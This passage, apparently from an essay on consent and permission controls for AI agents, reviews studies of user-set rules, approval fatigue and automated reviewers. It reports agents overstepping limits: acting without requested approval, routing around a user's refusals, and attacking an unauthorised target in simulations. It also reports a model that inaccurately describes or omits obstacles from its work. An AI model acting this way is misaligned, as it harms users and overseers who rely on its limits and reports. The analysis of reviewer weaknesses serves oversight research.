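The other objection is that people write the categories with familiar cases in mind, so the categories may miss the acts that nobody foresaw. *Overlaying Governance* makes a version of this point about existing credentials, noting that agents can produce new actions that no list contained.

How serious this is depends on whether the list permits or forbids. If Ana lists only what her agent may not do, it can do anything she never thought to forbid, whereas a list of what it may do makes it stop and ask her before doing anything else. If Luo's agent had been permitted to join only social networks for AI agents, it would have had to ask before creating a dating profile. With a permitting list, the agent asks more questions, including many about harmless acts. *Overlaying Governance* suggests limiting the resources an agent can access, because nobody can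 list every action. This also shortens the list. Ana can decide whether her agent needs access to her photographs, even though she may not be able to imagine everything it could do with them.

A list of what is permitted doesn't help when circumstances change the meaning of a familiar act. The invoice reminder that reached Ana's client on the morning of his wife's funeral would have passed a check on all seven dimensions.

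The delegation envelope could in principle catch this case, because the agent has to estimate whether Ana wants this letter sent, given everything it has seen, including the client's email about the funeral. That works only if the agent connects the email with the reminder. An agent should therefore treat a limit as the most it may do, and still consider whether the principal would reasonably expect each act within it. For the same reason, a company shouldn't be able to answer every complaint by showing that its agent stayed within the settings. The hotel guest gets her money back even though she authorised the payment, and a principal could have a similar right when a permitted act goes well beyond what she could have expected.

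A refund is a much better remedy for an unwanted purchase than for an unwanted letter, because nothing Ana recovers afterwards would undo sending the reminder to her client. She could have the agent hold such letters for a day before sending them, so that she could stop this one if she checked them in time.

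## What happens when people use permission controls

Supporters of graduated consent expect people who can set limits on an AI agent to set useful ones. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested this on 113 US adults who did not work in software. Each supervised an AI agent through the same simulated day, in which it handled an inbox, arranged a trip to the airport and finished some travel plans.

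The day's tasks required 11 of the agent's 18 actions, including booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach. The agent proposed calling the airport to confirm the flight, adding $12 travel insurance, buying a $25 lounge pass, posting publicly that the user was travelling, permanently deleting an old work timesheet, reading recent bank transactions and reading private messages.

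Yan compared three designs. In the first, participants approved or refused every action. In the second, a language model had reviewed the actions beforehand, allowing eight and leaving ten to the participant. In the third, participants set four rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five harmless actions, such as looking up the travel time, fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

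| | Approval of each action | Automated review | Advance rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent deciding, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Overreach prompts that participants approved | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |

After statistical adjustment, advance rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approval of each action, and 14.5 points less than automated review. The second difference was no longer statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Most required actions went ahead under all three designs. Advance rules reduced the number of prompts but didn't reliably save time.

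### Where the protection was lost

Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. The 35 people who wrote rules faced a total of 245 acts of overreach. Their rules blocked 31 of these, allowed 15 and prompted them to decide on the other 199. They approved 133 of those, which made up most of the 148 acts of overreach that went ahead.

The rules themselves did slightly more good than harm. If these participants had approved prompts at the automated review group's rate of 46%, about 92 of the 199 actions that triggered a prompt would have gone ahead, instead of 133. Adding the 15 that ran automatically makes 107 out of 245, so the rules group would have blocked 56% of the overreach, slightly more than automated review did.

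It isn't clear why participants who had written rules approved so much more. The people most opposed to an act had often ruled it out, so the prompts went to those who minded less. But this can't be the whole explanation, because even with the acts that "never" blocked included in the total, 60% of overreach went ahead under advance rules, compared with 46% under automated review. Tiredness doesn't explain it either, since the people who saw the most prompts approved the smallest share of the overreach. Perhaps participants who had written rules felt that any request reaching them had already passed a check, but Yan didn't ask for their reasons.

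### A preference without a commitment

Yan describes the result as a gap between preference and commitment. Choosing "allow" or "never" commits a person in advance. A person who chooses "ask" expresses a preference for deciding case by case, but commits to nothing until she answers the prompt.

The gap was clearest for private information. Every act in that category was overreach, so "never" would have blocked all of it without interfering with the day's tasks. But 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask" and only 10 chose "never". They couldn't have known that no useful request would come. Someone who can't foresee what an agent will do has a good reason not to rule actions out in advance, which makes it harder to get useful limits from the people who most need them.

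The categories were also too broad for many people's views. Before the simulated day, participants had judged two examples in each category, such as a small fee needed for something they had ordered and an optional extra they hadn't asked for. In 66 of the 140 cases they answered the two examples differently, and 53 of those cases became "ask" rules. Someone who would pay the fee but not for the extra can't express that with one rule about spending. A rule such as "up to $40 for things I asked for, and nothing else" would fit that person's view better. Broad categories don't explain everything, though, because in 22 cases a participant had answered "do it automatically" to both examples or "never" to both, and only half of these became the matching rule.

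The experiment therefore tested a crude version of graduated consent, which separated kinds of act but set no limits on amount, recipient or duration. It is good evidence that letting people write rules isn't enough to protect them, but it doesn't show whether more specific rules would protect them better or whether people would make the effort to write them.

The experiment's definition of failure is also open to question. Yan classed an act as overreach if the assigned tasks didn't call for it. But a participant who reads "Buy a $25 airport lounge pass" and taps "Allow" has given fresh consent, so the act falls within her permission. Of the 34 people who approved every action themselves, 30 allowed the call to the airport, which hardly looks like a lapse. More worryingly, participants who wrote rules often approved things they had earlier ruled out. They approved 24 of the 56 prompts they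 saw for kinds of action to which they had answered "never" before the task. They may have reconsidered once they saw the details, or they may have clicked without thinking.

No real money or data was at stake, which may have made clicking easier. The three designs also differed in several ways, so the result can't show that writing the rules caused the extra approvals. Near the end of recruitment, Yan assigned every new participant to the rules group to even out the group sizes. Among the 94 people from the original random assignment, the differences were larger, at 25 and 19 points, though only 16 of those people had written rules. Participants felt about equally in control under all three designs, so feeling in control is a poor guide to how well a control protects them.

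### Approval fatigue

People who get too many permission requests tend to start approving them without reading them, a habit known as approval fatigue. The problem is older than AI agents. Researchers studying Android phones in the early 2010s found that people overlooked or misunderstood the permissions apps requested.

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent for programmers, accepted 93% of permission prompts, according to the company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. By August 2026 they accepted 97% (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). These figures alone don't prove much, because most of the commands are harmless and even a careful reader would approve nearly all of them.

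Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company and told them that they were taking part in a coding study. During each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. About 17% refused when the command came early in the session, but only about 5% did when it came after 50 or more prompts. The testers may have been less careful than usual because none of their own work was at risk, or more careful because they knew that someone was evaluating them.

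Anthropic also found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes before starting work. The difference from single commands suggests that people think harder about one question covering a whole task than about the fortieth question within it, although plans may simply be wrong more often.

Many programmers switch the prompts off. In June 2026 about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting some commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were so broad that they allowed almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off altogether. Yan's participants, who had at most 18 decisions to make, mostly asked to keep making them. People who face dozens or hundreds a day often stop deciding case by case and give something close to all-or-nothing permission.

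*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports the same habits among programmers, based on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a later survey of 115 others. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, just under half said they read requests carefully, about a fifth said they approved by default, and a third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but after many similar requests "I stopped caring". Another, with three hours to deliver some work, didn't plan to read anything. The respondents were volunteers, many recruited through professional contacts and social media, and people probably overstate how carefully they read.

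Salerno and colleagues conclude that software shouldn't treat repeated approval as a preference, since people may approve repeatedly only because they are tired or in a hurry. This is a serious problem for systems that use people's past choices to predict what they would permit.

About 62% of respondents said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56% would never give it administrator control of a computer. Two-thirds were less willing to approve a request that didn't fit the task. Yan's experiment is a reason for some caution about these answers, because people who say "never" in a questionnaire can still click "allow" when the agent asks in the middle of a job.

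Some of the problems reported to Salerno and colleagues occurred within the limits people had set. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, and it changed others as well. The access it had been given allowed this, just as "Allow Always" allowed Muse to give out Robb's address. Another interviewee refused several requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which then stopped asking and carried on another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new method respected the refusals. Salerno and colleagues suggest letting users specify whether they are refusing one act or a whole approach. An agent told only not to open a password file could still look for the password elsewhere, unless the user had also refused anything that needs the password.

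### What the products offer

More than half of those practitioners wanted finer controls. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviewed 21 proposed systems for letting users set an agent's permissions, and tried five commercial AI agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. It found that the commercial agents mostly made users choose between constant permission requests and an automated reviewer they could not see into or control.

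Sometimes a user didn't know she had made this choice. Anthropic's Claude chatbot had three settings, including "Needs approval" as well as "Always allow" and "Blocked", but in one test it created an email draft without asking. When Michael and Roesner asked why, it answered that it had inferred permission from their request. That inference may have been fair, but a person who chooses "Needs approval" has asked the software not to rely on such inferences.

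Permissions were also hard to withdraw. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for desktop work, let users give it access to a folder but not revoke that access. New sessions started without the permission, but it still applied when users reopened old ones. Michael and Roesner found no way to end it permanently except through the computer's operating system or by uninstalling the app. If consent is revocable by default, this is a worse fault than too many prompts, because it leaves people with a permission they no longer want and can't easily end.

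Researchers' proposals were often better at enforcing rules but worse at letting people change their minds. Twelve of the 21 enforced their rules without relying on a language model's judgment, but only six clearly let users alter or revoke a permission, and two of those six allowed it only between sessions. Most also aimed to save users effort, but usually by predicting what users wanted or translating their plain-language instructions. None combined low effort, precise rules and reliable enforcement.

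### Automated review

If people approve almost every request, showing them fewer requests might protect them better. On 14 August 2026 Anthropic made automated review the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, and in October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps.

A separate language model reviews the agent's riskier actions before they happen. It receives the user's messages and the proposed actions, but not the agent's own explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it to approve something. A quick first check flags anything suspicious, and a slower second check reviews what was flagged. If the reviewer blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software goes back to asking the user.

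In the experiment with 1,053 testers, the reviewer blocked 937 (89%) of the dangerous commands, including 800 that the testers had approved. Requiring approval from both would have raised the total to just 943, because the testers stopped only six commands that the reviewer would have allowed. Anthropic was testing its own product, but only a very large bias could explain a difference of that size.

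Those commands were obviously dangerous, but overreach often isn't. Anthropic also tested the reviewer on 52 real cases in which Claude Code had gone beyond what an employee wanted. It missed 17% of them, or about nine. Because somebody had noticed all 52 cases, the true miss rate could be higher.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger but wrongly decided that the user had consented. For example, when a user wrote "Clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), the reviewer treated this as permission for the agent to force-push, which overwrites the existing version history. Ana's agent similarly treated "clear out my inbox" as permission to delete a legal notice. Automated review therefore has the same difficulty as philosophers and courts in deciding how much an instruction authorises, and Anthropic hasn't found a way to reword the reviewer's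 instructions that fixes this without doing more harm than good.

A stricter reviewer would catch more of the real cases but block more ordinary actions. The quick first check missed only 6.6% of the real cases when Anthropic used it alone, but it would have blocked 85 of every 1,000 ordinary actions, compared with four for the two checks together.

Yan's automated reviewer shows why a person still has to answer questions. It flagged all seven acts of overreach, but participants then allowed nearly half of them. Blocking everything the reviewer flagged would have prevented all seven, but it would also have blocked the user's ride to the airport.

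A reviewer that looks for danger can also miss ordinary overreach, as Claude Code's reviewer did in the ConLeash test. A safety check may not stop an agent from reading the wrong folder or buying an unwanted lounge pass.

### Whether a reviewer can consent for someone

Suppose Ana turns on automated review, and the reviewer allows her agent to book a hotel she wouldn't have chosen. Ana never sees the booking. Whether she consented to it depends on what she authorised the reviewer to allow.

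Ana might have set up the reviewer as a filter, to stop acts that look dangerous or unwanted. Passing the filter means only that no reason to stop the act was found. A security guard who lets Ben into a building doesn't give him permission to use Ana's office. If the reviewer is a filter, the booking was permitted only if Ana's instruction already covered it, and the reviewer's decision is just some evidence that it did.

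Alternatively, she might have told the reviewer to decide for her on hotels under €150. She has then consented to a procedure, as she could by telling the agent to predict her choices, so a booking within that limit has her permission even if she dislikes the hotel. But if the reviewer approves one for €400, it has exceeded its authority. If that approval counted as her permission, a mistake by the reviewer would widen the permission it was supposed to enforce.

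Most people who use automated review have probably only set up a filter. Many have it because a company made it the default, and if someone never noticed the default, it is weak evidence that they handed over any decisions. People who choose automated review after reading what it does are in a different position, but even they usually want fewer interruptions and don't intend to let software decide what they permit. So a company shouldn't be able to answer Ana's complaint by saying that its own reviewer approved the booking.

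### Agents that don't keep to the limits

Separate software can enforce a spending limit, but the agent itself has to follow limits such as "ask before you contact anyone new". Some models follow such limits much better than others.

In September 2026 OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the company's tests had found that the model sometimes continued a task without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe and inaccurately reported what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope and authorisation.

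The model was better than its predecessor at persisting when a task became difficult. In ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, Jain describes a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness". An agent that gives up at the first obstacle is of little use, but some obstacles are deliberate limits. An agent that gave up more easily would have left Alice a message when the online document with her card details was unavailable.

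OpenAI's other models don't show a steady improvement. The company reported that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended. It later built a test that gives a model a very hard or impossible task to see whether it exceeds its instructions. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases, while GPT-6 Astra never did. But the UK's AI Security Institute got very different results in simulated cyberattacks, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. GPT-6 Astra attacked a software supplier without authorisation in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra sometimes reasoned that an act was out of scope and did it anyway, because it judged that the act was harmless or that nobody had expressly forbidden it.

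The two results are compatible, because each test covers one kind of situation and the institute ran its simulations without OpenAI's usual safeguards. The institute also noted that the model may have realised it was in a simulation. Still, a score of zero in one test doesn't show that a model will respect limits elsewhere.

OpenAI released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the company's own safety report, which puts the new model about level with GPT-6 Astra, the model the institute had tested, on most tests of whether it behaves as intended. That is somewhat reassuring after GPT-6.1, but GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. As with Ana's savings, a user's approval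 of such a report wouldn't cover what it left out.

### Duties in place of consent

These findings support the rival conclusion that consent should carry less weight. If people refuse only one in seven dangerous commands, and answer "ask" when invited to set limits, their approval is weak evidence of what they want. On this view, the law should put duties on the companies that run AI agents, because better consent forms wouldn't make the agents safer. An agent would have to serve its user's interests, start with safe settings and stay within them unless the user clearly chose otherwise, and the company would pay for any harm the agent caused.

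Jenkins and colleagues support part of this argument. They compare asking for consent at every step with cookie banners, which have taught people to click without reading. They also point out that human oversight achieves little unless the person can understand what is happening and has the power to intervene. An agent's user often sees only the final result, while another company holds the records of how the agent reached it. But they want to redesign consent as well as allocate responsibility, and they don't argue that duties should replace consent.

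Duties have the advantage of working while the user is asleep, and they can protect users in the same way as bystanders. A company that had to refund every unwanted lounge pass would soon sell fewer of them.

But a company can't be loyal to Ana without knowing what she wants. Among Yan's participants who approved every action themselves, 88% wanted the agent to call the airport, 32% wanted the lounge pass and 21% wanted the public post about their trip. A default can allow the phone call, since most people want it, and rule out the public post, since anyone who wants one can easily write it. Neither default suits the lounge pass, because an agent that never buys it lets down about a third of its users, and one that always buys it spends the others' money against their wishes. Even a loyal agent has to find out from Ana whether she wants the pass.

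Liability has the same problem, because if Ana demands a refund for the pass, someone has to decide whether she asked for it. If the company always had to refund her, people could use the lounge and then get their money back, and companies would respond by building agents that refuse to buy anything. The company could defend itself with evidence of what she wanted, which would mostly be things she had said or chosen.

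Someone who favours duties can reply that a click on "Allow" is poor evidence, and the experiment with the 1,053 testers strongly supports this. A court could give more weight to the words of Ana's request, a plan she had corrected or a spending limit she had set herself, and almost none to the last of fifty approvals in an afternoon. Companies would then have a reason to ask fewer and better questions, because approvals they got by wearing people down would no longer protect them.
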